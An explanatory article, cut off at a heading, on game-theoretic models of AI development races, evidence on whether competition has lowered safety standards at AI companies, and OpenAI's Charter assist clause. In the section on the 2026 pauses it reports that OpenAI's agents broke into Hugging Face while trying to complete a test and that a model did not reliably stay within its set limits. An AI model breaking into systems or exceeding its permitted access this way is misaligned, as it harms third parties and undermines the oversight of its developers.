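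With payoffs of a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, both companies prefer mutual cooperation, worth 3, to mutual defection, worth 1. But if its rival is careful, a company gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and if its rival is careless, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. It does better to defect either way, so no level of trust is enough to make it cooperate. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known collective action problem. The formula does not apply here because a is less than c, and it would give the impossible answer of −1.

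If something lowers the reward for defecting alone from 5 to 2, a company with a careful rival does better by being careful too. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 1), or 1/2. If the loss from being the only careful company also shrinks, so that b rises from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 1/3. The company will then be careful even if it thinks its rival will probably defect, as long as it puts the chance of a careful rival above 1/3.

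Below the threshold, both companies still defect. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, and which one the companies reach depends on what they expect of each other. The companies may have different payoffs and therefore different thresholds, and each must meet its own for both to cooperate.

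### Five factors

From the game, Askell and colleagues derive five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to one of the five quantities. OpenAI illustrated most of them with examples from other industries in its summary of the paper:

| Factor | Change that favours cooperation | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies commit publicly to high safety standards and work together on safety benchmarks |
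| Shared upside | a rises | At Risk Salon events, people who work on fraud and compliance at different companies discuss how to reduce risks |
| Low exposure | b rises | The EU requires lead-free solder in electronics, so a manufacturer that keeps using lead cannot take EU customers from the others |
| Low advantage | c falls | A USB connector that departs from the standard does not fit most devices, so its maker gains little |
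| Shared downside | d falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear power industry set up its own body to evaluate plants |

The last two factors can be confusing because a lower value makes cooperation more likely. A company is more inclined to cooperate if it would gain less by cheating, or if the result would be a disaster for all when every company cheats.

Footnote 43 of the paper reverses two of these directions. According to the footnote, a company's incentive to cooperate increases as c rises and b falls, which contradicts the paper's payoff table, its list of factors and the condition in footnote 42. For example, with payoffs of 3, 0, 2 and 1 the threshold is 1/2, and if c rises to 2.5 the threshold rises to 2/3, so cooperation becomes harder. The two letters were evidently swapped, and the paper's main argument does not depend on the footnote.

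The same footnote contains a less obvious mistake, the claim that more trust always strengthens the incentive to cooperate except in anti-coordination games, where each player wants to do the opposite of the other. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting is better than cooperating by 1 + p, so the more a company trusts its rival, the more it gains by exploiting it. Trust helps only if a + d is greater than b + c, which is false for these payoffs but true once c falls to 2. Efforts to build trust between companies may therefore achieve little until something reduces the reward for cutting corners.

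Increasing shared downside alone can also fail to make both companies cooperate. If mutual defection gets much worse, with d falling from 1 to −1 and the other payoffs staying at 3, 0 and 5, the game becomes an anti-coordination game. A company now does best to be careful if its rival is careless, since mutual carelessness is the worst outcome, and to be careless if its rival is careful. It cooperates only if its trust that the rival will cooperate is below 1/3. A severe enough risk can therefore lead one company to be careful and the other to rely on it.

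*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this kind of free-riding among AI companies today. A disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island could destroy public trust in the whole industry and bring on an "AI winter", a long collapse of the field. Every company would gain from preventing that, but each would rather the others paid for it. The paper proposes requiring companies to buy insurance, which might raise their profits if it prevented such a disaster.

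The factors also help explain why outside rules work. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 3 on any company that develops AI irresponsibly. In the original game, this lowers c from 5 to 2 and d from 1 to −2. Each company then does better by cooperating whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other. Buyers who pay more for safe products and less for unsafe ones change all four payoffs in ways that favor cooperation. Liability mainly lowers c, because a company that might have to pay for accidents gains less by rushing.

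Other features of the industry make cooperation harder. A narrow gap between the leading companies raises c, and it also lowers trust, because each company knows the other feels the same temptation. A company that underestimates the risks of its systems sees little harm in cutting corners, and a more cautious rival that notices this has good reason to expect that it won't cooperate.

Companies have some reason to improve the game themselves. In the example, each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if neither is, so each could give up as much as 2 for an arrangement that reliably moved them from the second outcome to the first. Askell and colleagues call this gain the cooperation surplus. They note that some industries, such as nuclear power and chemicals, have set up schemes to regulate themselves, with mixed results.

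### One race or many rounds

Askell and colleagues expect their one-shot game to be too pessimistic about cooperation, because real companies interact repeatedly. The prospect of future cooperation makes caution more valuable, and the threat of retaliation makes cutting corners less valuable. They suggest that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore be more like a stag hunt.

For example, suppose the payoffs are the original 3, 0, 5 and 1, and that after each round there is a 3/4 chance of another, so the companies play four rounds on average. Each company either always defects, or cooperates until its rival defects and defects from then on. If both follow the second plan, each expects a total of 12. If one always defects and its rival follows the second plan, the first company gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 8, while the rival expects 3.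 If both always defect, each expects 4.

Dividing these totals by four gives averages per round of 3, 0.75, 2 and 1. Repetition lowers c from 5 to 2, because the rival stops cooperating after the first round, and raises b from 0 to 0.75, because the victim can protect itself. The threshold is now 1/5. Companies that would never cooperate in a single round may cooperate over several, even with little trust.

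This depends on there being enough future rounds. If the chance of another round is only 1/4, mutual cooperation brings a total of 4 and defecting against a cooperative rival brings 5.33, so defecting is better again. With these payoffs, the chance of another round has to be above 1/2 for cooperation to be the better choice. If AI progress were very sudden or rapid, which was the scenario that worried OpenAI most, one company might get so far ahead that its rivals could no longer retaliate. Askell and colleagues accept that the game would then be closer to a single round and that companies would have less reason to cooperate.

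At the other extreme, the race may have no finish line. Askell and colleagues think their analysis applies to such races if being first still brings at least a moderate advantage, several companies are competing, and none has an entrenched lead. But endless races tend to leave one company far ahead, and the larger its lead, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed.

Retaliation also requires a company to notice that its rival has defected. In the example with a 3/4 chance of another round, a company that always cooperates gets 12. A company that defects from the start gets 8 if its rival notices after one round, 11 if it takes two, and 13.25 if it takes three, so cooperation breaks down when noticing takes three rounds.

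In the 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, how much hidden progress matters depends on the risk. At intermediate levels of risk, the threat of a future race can keep both companies at a safe pace only if the delay between building a system and deploying it is short enough. Whatever the delay, the threat fails if the risk is low and can work if it is high. Both companies racing remains a possible equilibrium however short the delay. Companies that care more about future profits are also more likely to hold back, which fits the argument about repeated play.

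Trust depends on what rivals do, so a company that shows more trust in another gives it a reason to trust more in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, since a company that retaliates against every apparent breach may start a race over a misunderstanding.

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives this some support. Players who made an unsafe choice in the first round were more likely to make unsafe choices later, although the link was weaker in the most complete version of the analysis. The researchers also simulated a population of players with four strategies. Some players were always safe, some were always unsafe, and others responded to their opponent's last move, starting with either a safe or an unsafe choice. When the maximum risk was 10%, the always unsafe players did best. At 60%, the most successful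 players responded to their opponent but started unsafe, and at 90% they responded and started safe. The always safe players did not come to dominate at any of the three levels. In the simulation that best fitted the real players, behaviour was much more random and no strategy was so clearly ahead.

### Four strategies

Askell and colleagues use the five factors to assess what companies and others could do. They recommend four strategies as "robustly desirable", meaning that each substantially improves at least one factor and is unlikely to do much harm to the others.

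One way to encourage cooperation is to correct mistaken beliefs. A company may think it can safely ignore safety and security risks, or that its interests conflict with its rivals' more than they really do. It may also care too much about doing better than its rivals and too little about how well it does. Correcting these beliefs can change how the company sees all four payoffs, even if the true payoffs stay the same. Public statements can also raise trust by making it common knowledge that companies share the same concerns. Askell and colleagues cite the Asilomar AI Principles as an example, though they admit that such statements were still abstract. They also advise against unnecessarily hostile talk about AI races, because such talk may become self-fulfilling.

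Companies can also work together on research, as far as competition law and security allow. Askell and colleagues suggest joint work on proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, shared datasets for safety research, agreed benchmarks, and defences against threats such as fake audio and video. If a joint project makes safety cheaper, companies gain less by cutting corners, and careful companies lose less when others do. Joint projects also let companies see what the others are working on, which builds trust. Companies did little of this in 2019, partly because they found it hard to separate their research from their product plans. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites the 2019 paper and recommends joint safety research as one way to avoid a race to the bottom.

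Askell and colleagues also propose greater openness. A company can publish the principles behind its decisions, explain why it has released or withheld a system, let outsiders visit, or pay people who find faults in its software. This can make rivals less worried about being the only careful company and more confident that its statements are true. They do not want companies to publish private data or systems that are easy to misuse. They suggest that companies open up step by step, each waiting for the other, so that neither gains much by cheating at any one step. They link the resulting confidence in others' cooperation to shared downside, but by their own definitions it belongs under high trust.

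Whether openness is as safe as Askell and colleagues claim depends on what a company reveals. Evidence that it tests its systems carefully should increase its rivals' trust. But if it reveals that its latest system is almost as good as theirs, they may conclude that the race is close, which Askell and colleagues themselves regard as a reason for less cooperation. The 2013 model supports this concern.

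Finally, companies, governments and others can reward high safety standards or punish low ones. They can praise or criticise companies publicly, buy from the careful ones, or pass laws with penalties. Askell and colleagues also mention giving careful companies early access to the newest computing hardware, which would help them develop faster. In their view, good incentives would improve all five factors. In the game, incentives are also the most dependable strategy, because a large enough reward or penalty makes cooperation the best choice even without trust. But someone has to decide who deserves the reward, which again requires the difficult judgement of how safe a system is.

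Askell and colleagues say which direction each of the four strategies should move the factors, but they don't estimate by how much. They leave the details to later research and experiment.

### Limits of the argument

The game is deliberately simple, and the paper lists several ways in which it departs from reality. Companies can spend more or less on safety rather than choosing between full cooperation and none, and a company might keep up its testing while cutting its research on social effects. A company may also defect unintentionally because it has not foreseen the effect of spending so little. When an agreement is vague, it can be unclear whether a company has broken it, so the others do not know whether to respond.

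These problems make the threshold less useful as a practical guide. To calculate it, a company would have to quantify its own payoffs and its rival's behaviour, and decide how much safety spending is enough. The formula is more useful for seeing which changes help and which have to come first.

The game also has only two players. Suppose instead that there are five companies, each with a threshold of 1/3, and that a careful company benefits from cooperation only if all four rivals are careful too. The chance that all four are careful must then be above 1/3, so if their choices are independent, the company has to be about 76% confident in each of them. The paper leaves open how the problem changes with the number of developers and whether government-led projects would behave differently from companies.

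Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed research on AI and collective action in 2021 and concluded that it was generally not well grounded in the social science on the subject, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*. This is only partly fair to Askell and colleagues, who draw on Elster, Thomas Schelling's work on conflict and research into how industries regulate themselves. But the 2019 game does not distinguish, as de Neufville and Baum do, between situations where a single actor can decide the outcome for everyone and situations where the outcome depends on the combined actions of many. If one careless company could cause a catastrophe, persuading most of the industry to be careful would not be enough.

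De Neufville and Baum discuss three kinds of solution: government regulation, private markets and self-organising communities. They doubt that any one can deal with every collective action problem in AI. Askell and colleagues put more weight on what the industry can do itself, although their strategies also include laws and economic incentives.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh have a different reservation about the 2019 paper, which they list among works that analyse AI competition without a formal model. The paper does contain a game, but it represents the payoffs only by letters. Fudenberg and Koh derive theirs from company profits, the speed of research and the probability of an accident. Askell and colleagues do not, so they cannot calculate when a race would occur. They say it is an open question whether AI development will become a collective action problem and, if so, how serious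 it would be.

Later authors have often agreed that responsible AI is a collective action problem but proposed different solutions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites the paper for this idea, then suggests regulation and treaties that would make safe practices mandatory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work in the long term.

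In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of research on AI safety and AI ethics, roughly 14% to 16% of the papers included the idea that race incentives make safety a collective action problem. Those papers largely agree that competition undermines precautions, but differ mainly on whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforce it.

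## Whether competition has lowered safety standards at AI companies

In 2019 Askell and colleagues could only speculate about how AI companies would behave under pressure. By the end of 2026 the companies had published and rewritten safety policies, experienced accidents, and stopped work on models they wanted to finish. The companies' own policies are the best evidence that competition lowers safety standards, while their 2026 pauses in model development are the best evidence against it.

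### What would count as evidence

Competition lowers safety standards when a company does less safety work than it otherwise would because a rival has moved, or because it expects one to. A company may also do too little safety testing even without rivals, because it underrates the danger or lacks people who know how to test.

The best evidence that competition has lowered safety standards would be a dated record of a decision, such as one showing that managers cut planned safety tests from six weeks to two and gave a competitor's launch announcement as their reason. Outsiders almost never see such records, so they rely on published policies, announcements of delays, and what employees tell journalists. A weakened policy is also weaker evidence than a cancelled test, since a company can relax its rules and still work as carefully as before.

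### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It described capability levels at which a model could become dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards required at each level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment, whatever other companies did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

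Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem", the term OpenAI's researchers used in 2019. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the less careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

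Anthropic has stated in its own policy that it weakened a safety promise because of what competitors might do, but it adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" and gives no example of a rival that had already cut its safeguards. Its other statements make competition sound like a current pressure. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to Business Insider. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

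Competition was also only one of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the new version. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests do not prove that it is high. Anthropic also said that the US federal government had done little about AI safety, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements at all. A company with no competitors would face that last difficulty too, since the research organisation RAND has described a security standard against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

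Anthropic lists in an appendix what it will do in three situations that depend on competitors. The fourth row below is the case the list leaves out. "Highly capable" means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads in highly capable models | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
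| Every competitor with such models has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific to this case | No promise |

The first row resembles the 2013 race model, in which the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead allows. In the second row, Anthropic cooperates if it has strong evidence that all the others do, and each additional competitor makes that evidence harder to obtain. The last row is the situation that worried Askell and colleagues most.

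These commitments may already matter. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, describes two versions of the documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public in November 2026. On 2 November the company warned that it might be approaching its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. On 10 November it indicated that the threshold should be treated as reached. If Anthropic still defines that threshold and "highly capable" as it did in February, it now has to decide which row of the table applies to it.

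In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to stop development whenever it thinks that appropriate. This is a weaker assurance than the old one, because rivals and the public can't hold Anthropic to something it is only free to do. The July text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the appendix on competitors.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely see the change as a broken commitment, and that some of them now disregard any laboratory's safety promises (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). This distrust could matter as much as the lost pledge, because a company that expects its rivals to drop their promises has less reason to keep its own.

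None of this shows that Anthropic did less safety work after February. The promise it withdrew was about models it had not yet built, and it kept its existing safeguards. The new version also requires it to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

### OpenAI's right to adjust

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks and prepares for capabilities that could cause severe harm. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.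 Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision.

The conditions limit a race to the bottom without ruling one out. Two companies that both adopt this rule cannot keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But if a third company releases a dangerous system with hardly any safeguards, both may lower theirs to just above its level, and the only other condition is that each judges for itself that the overall risk has not grown.

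OpenAI promised to announce any use of the provision, so any use should become public. The provision may not last, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

### Reports of shorter testing

There is less evidence about what AI companies do than about the rules they set. In its coverage of the April 2025 update, The Decoder cited recent reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. The race claim predicts such cuts at companies under commercial pressure.

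But a shorter review is not always weaker. OpenAI was introducing automated tests at the same time, supplemented by in-depth reviews, and automation can do the same testing in fewer days. Judging whether competition weakened the reviews would require knowing which tests OpenAI ran on each model, which it dropped, and whether a competitor's plans influenced those choices. Without that information, the reports give reason to suspect that it did, but they do not establish it.

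### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a test. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work that could run code or reach the internet, then added isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 7 August, it paused internal work on its next model, Astra, until that work met stricter security controls.

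OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports a two-week pause for models meant for release, while the company's largest planned run stayed on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

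Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If a company with no spare machines needed that much extra computing for all of its work, it would get about a sixth less done.

Other companies also paused or delayed work. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests. The same month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that his company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns.

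In late November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models.

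Companies that give up weeks of progress like this are not letting competition drive every decision. But competition may still have lowered safety standards if companies are less cautious than they would be without rivals. For example, a company might pause for two weeks when it would otherwise have paused for two months.

### Accidents, lawsuits or cooperation?

Most of these pauses followed accidents or alarming test results. OpenAI maintains that its August measures were not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach, but it took them within weeks of the breach and of its assessment of Astra. An accident gives companies more reason to be careful, so they become more careful after one even if they were racing before it. OpenAI could have isolated its agents more strictly before July, and outsiders do not know whether competition was the reason it had not.

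Liability is a weaker explanation for the timing. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in November on new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control of their systems. The suits came too late to have caused the August pauses, though lawyers may have anticipated them. The suits could have contributed more to Anthropic's later delay, though the company does not link the two.

Cooperation is the weakest explanation for the pauses. Each company stopped without waiting for the others, although in June Anthropic had supported a general pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI described its decision to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted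 summary of a company post. OpenAI argued there that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, and Anthropic too now wants rules that cover everyone.

Accidents are a less likely explanation for Anthropic's six-week delay, since Amodei said it was not a response to any incident or specific concern. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, questions whether outsiders can know the delay happened, since only Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. According to the post, Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and listed safety measures among the risks to its business. The post treats this as a sign that Anthropic did postpone something, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn.

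How much the delay cost Anthropic is equally hard to judge. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to hurt the company. But an index provider added the shares to its indexes the same day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. And if the October filing had already disclosed the delay, the announcement was not entirely new.

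An earlier case may have involved a larger sacrifice. The blog post quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is consistent with models of racing, because a company several months ahead can be careful without falling behind. Restraint by a company level with or behind its rivals would be stronger evidence against the race claim.

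### How long a lead lasts

A race to the bottom also requires that being first is very valuable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

That is not long enough to win a market by being first, which weakens the case for taking risks to be first. A company that comes second this month will probably have another chance soon. However, the rewards that Askell and colleagues listed do not all disappear when a better model comes out. Customers who have built their software around one company's model may stay, and so may the investors and researchers attracted by a few weeks in first place.

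The same record also shows that the race is close, which encourages companies to cut corners. Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly as long as a company typically stays in the lead by this measure. The comparison is rough, because a delay at the start of training may not postpone the release by the same amount, and a company can lead on tests without leading in sales.

Leads may also become more valuable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed that much of the increase came from the help of AI, WPXI reports. At twice the speed, a six-week lead represents as much progress as a twelve-week lead did before. If the leader's models also speed up its research more than its rivals' models speed up theirs,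 the gap could widen. Askell and colleagues treated the idea that a company could pull far ahead in this way as speculative, and frequent changes of leader up to mid-2026 suggest that it had not yet happened.

### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's founders expected competition to raise safety standards as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push others to copy them. Once a company publishes a safety technique, its rivals can use it. If it publishes detailed analyses of risk, the public can better supervise the industry. And if careful work attracts good staff and customers, other companies have a selfish reason to be careful.

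Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the 2019 game, this would reduce the disadvantage of being the only careful company, since its caution would help it recruit.

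There is some evidence that safety policies spread. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own in 2023, and that governments in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. The order of events is consistent with imitation, but also with companies responding to the same public worries at about the same time. The evidence from recruitment depends on Amodei's own account.

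The mechanism rewards only what recruits, customers and journalists can see. They can read a published policy, but they mostly can't see how thorough a test was or how secure a computer cluster is. Imitation can also spread weaker standards. If OpenAI and Google followed Anthropic when it promised to pause, they could also follow its later retreat. In February, some outsiders asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

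Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He considers even the highest current safety standards badly inadequate for systems far more capable than people, and so thinks raising other companies to those standards does too little to justify going faster. He also notes that Amodei accepts a company in second place can still lead by example, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz worries that job candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

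Their disagreement depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals compared with how much it makes them more careful, which nobody has measured. Someone who thinks today's best practices are nearly good enough, and that rivals would race at about the same speed without Anthropic, will tend to agree with Amodei. Anthropic's stock market debut adds further pressure. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, fears that public shareholders will push the company to protect its competitive advantage (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*).

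### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of competition would require comparing the same companies with and without rivals, but no leading developer has worked without rivals in recent years. Comparing the same company at different times doesn't solve the problem. Between 2023 and 2026, competition grew, but so did the models' abilities, the number of accidents, political pressure, and the companies' knowledge of how to test. Any of these could have changed a safety policy.

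Anthropic's written explanation for revising its pledge names competitors, but one cannot tell whether the company would have kept the pledge in a less competitive market, because it also believed that it could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

Laboratory experiments can hold more things constant, but the race game by Fernández Domingos and Han has the same gap, because each player's opponent was a real person reacting to that player's choices. Pairing people with computer opponents, some programmed to play safely and others unsafely, would be a cleaner test. It would still be weak evidence of how managers behave, since they have investors, lawyers and safety staff around them.

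Better records from companies could reduce the uncertainty. Under the 2026 policy, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. Its board and the trust that oversees the company must then explicitly approve the report. Such a report would come close to the dated record of a decision that outsiders now lack. But Anthropic has to provide this account only if it concludes that the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and it makes that judgement itself.

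## OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it

Anthropic's policy sets out how careful the company will be while it competes. OpenAI's 2018 Charter made a more radical promise: in one situation, the company would stop competing and help its competitor instead.

OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit with no commercial products. It named no author and said the text drew on two years of strategy work and comments from many people inside and outside the organisation. Under the heading "Long-term safety", OpenAI says it fears that the last stage of AGI development will become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It leaves the details to case-by-case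 agreements, but gives better-than-even odds of "success" within two years as an example of a triggering condition. Campaigners call the promise the stop-and-assist commitment, or the assist clause.

### What the words commit OpenAI to

The Charter does not define "value-aligned". The term most naturally means that a project shares OpenAI's mission of AGI benefiting all of humanity. The Charter also commits OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", so a project that wanted AGI mainly to enrich its owners would presumably not qualify. But stated values do little to distinguish developers, since Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes very similar promises to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

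People often summarise the clause as a promise to help a safer rival, but OpenAI wrote that the rival had to be "safety-conscious", not that it had to be safer than OpenAI. A project that took safety seriously but tested slightly less than OpenAI could still qualify. In practice OpenAI would surely compare the two, since it would have little reason to help a less careful project win.

The phrase "before we do" is ambiguous. It may mean that OpenAI will stop competing if a rival gets close to AGI while OpenAI is still some way off, or if the rival looks likely to build AGI first, even when both are close. Under the first reading, the promise does not apply to a race in which both are close to AGI, which is the most dangerous kind.

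OpenAI hedged the triggering condition twice, with "typical" and "might be", so it could choose a different one. Taken literally, the condition would be met early. Suppose a rival has exactly an even chance of reaching AGI within two years, and its chance of success is the same every month. The chance that it succeeds in the first six months is then only about 16%, so OpenAI would have to stop competing long before anyone knew whether the rival would succeed. Stopping early makes sense because help and extra time are worth more before the last few months. It is also unclear whether "success" means building AGI or building it safely, and the two could have very different probabilities.

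"Stop competing" had a simpler meaning in 2018, when OpenAI competed only through research. Now that it has millions of customers, it might have to withdraw its products, or only stop training more capable models while still selling its existing ones. "Assisting" could mean anything from giving safety advice to merging with the rival. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, mentions computing power, talent and intellectual property as things OpenAI could offer.

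OpenAI did not appoint a person, committee or outside body to judge whether a rival qualifies, how close it is to building AGI, or how much help is enough, so by default OpenAI makes these judgments itself.

The Charter's next principle, a commitment to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, is in tension with this promise. OpenAI could keep both commitments by trying to lead and then giving way if a trustworthy developer gets ahead. But a company that has spent years trying to lead will have staff, investors and habits suited to competing, which would make it harder to stop.

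### Five assumptions behind the promise

The case for the clause rests on five assumptions, of which OpenAI spells out only the first:

1. Developers cut safety work when a race to AGI is nearly over.
2. They cut less when fewer of them are racing.
3. The project in front deserves to be trusted with AGI.
4. OpenAI will recognise the moment when it should stop.
5. It will then keep its word.

The models and company records already discussed give some support to the idea that late races lead companies to neglect safety. In the simulation by Han and colleagues, unsafe development spreads when a large prize is near and dies out when it is far away, which fits a promise that applies only at the end. But two years may be too short. If the safety methods needed for AGI take five years to develop, a race in the first three could do the damage before the clause applied. Supporters can reply that nothing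 stops OpenAI from assisting earlier, and that some relief at the end is better than none.

The promise might also make the race worse. If developers expect OpenAI to give its staff and computers to whoever gets close first, they have more reason to hurry. But OpenAI promised to help only a safety-conscious project, so a developer that cuts corners to get ahead may lose that help. This condition discourages cutting corners if OpenAI can tell careful developers from careless ones.

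### Would one racer fewer help?

Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams. In their 2013 model, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and µ and e both equal 1, each team's safety level is 1/n, where n is the number of teams. Merging three teams into two raises safety from a third to a half and lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 50%. A merger matters less when there are more teams. Going from six to five lowers the risk only from 83% to 80%.

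If each team knows its own capability, a merger can even increase the risk. At e = 0.5 and µ = 3, the risk rises from 7.4% with three teams to 8.3% with two. A team takes full precautions once its capability reaches 1.5 in a two-way race or 2 in a three-way race. The winner falls short of that threshold in 25% of two-way races and 30% of three-way races. But the best of three teams tends to fall short by less than the best of two, so the average risk when the winner does fall short is 33% with two teams and 25% with three. Multiplying the two percentages for each race gives its total risk.

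These calculations treat a merger as if a team picked at random had vanished. Under the assist clause, the team that stops is behind the leader, and it hands over its resources. This matters most when every team knows the others' capabilities, because the leader's precautions then depend on its lead over its closest rival. With three teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the averages are:

| What happens | Leader's average lead over its closest remaining rival | Average risk of disaster |
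|---|---|---|
| All three teams race | 0.25 | 75% |
| The team in third place stops | 0.25 | 75% |
| The team in second place stops | 0.50 | 50% |

The promise is valuable if OpenAI is the leader's closest rival. If OpenAI is third, stopping has no effect in this version of the model, and only its help matters. At e = 1, the leader puts any capability it gains from that help into precautions until it is fully safe.

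The promise could also do some good before anyone stops. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve it. In the model, a team that feels this way has an enmity of zero towards a trustworthy rival. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2, OpenAI has 1.0 and a third team has 0.5, and that the leader and the third team have an enmity of 1. If the leader fears that OpenAI will cut corners to overtake it, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If it believes OpenAI's promise, it has to worry only about the third team and can raise its safety level to 0.7, the same level as if OpenAI had already dropped out.

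But this depends on the leader believing the promise, and the third team, which made no such promise, could still be close enough behind to keep pressure on the leader.

### Trusting the leader and knowing when to stop

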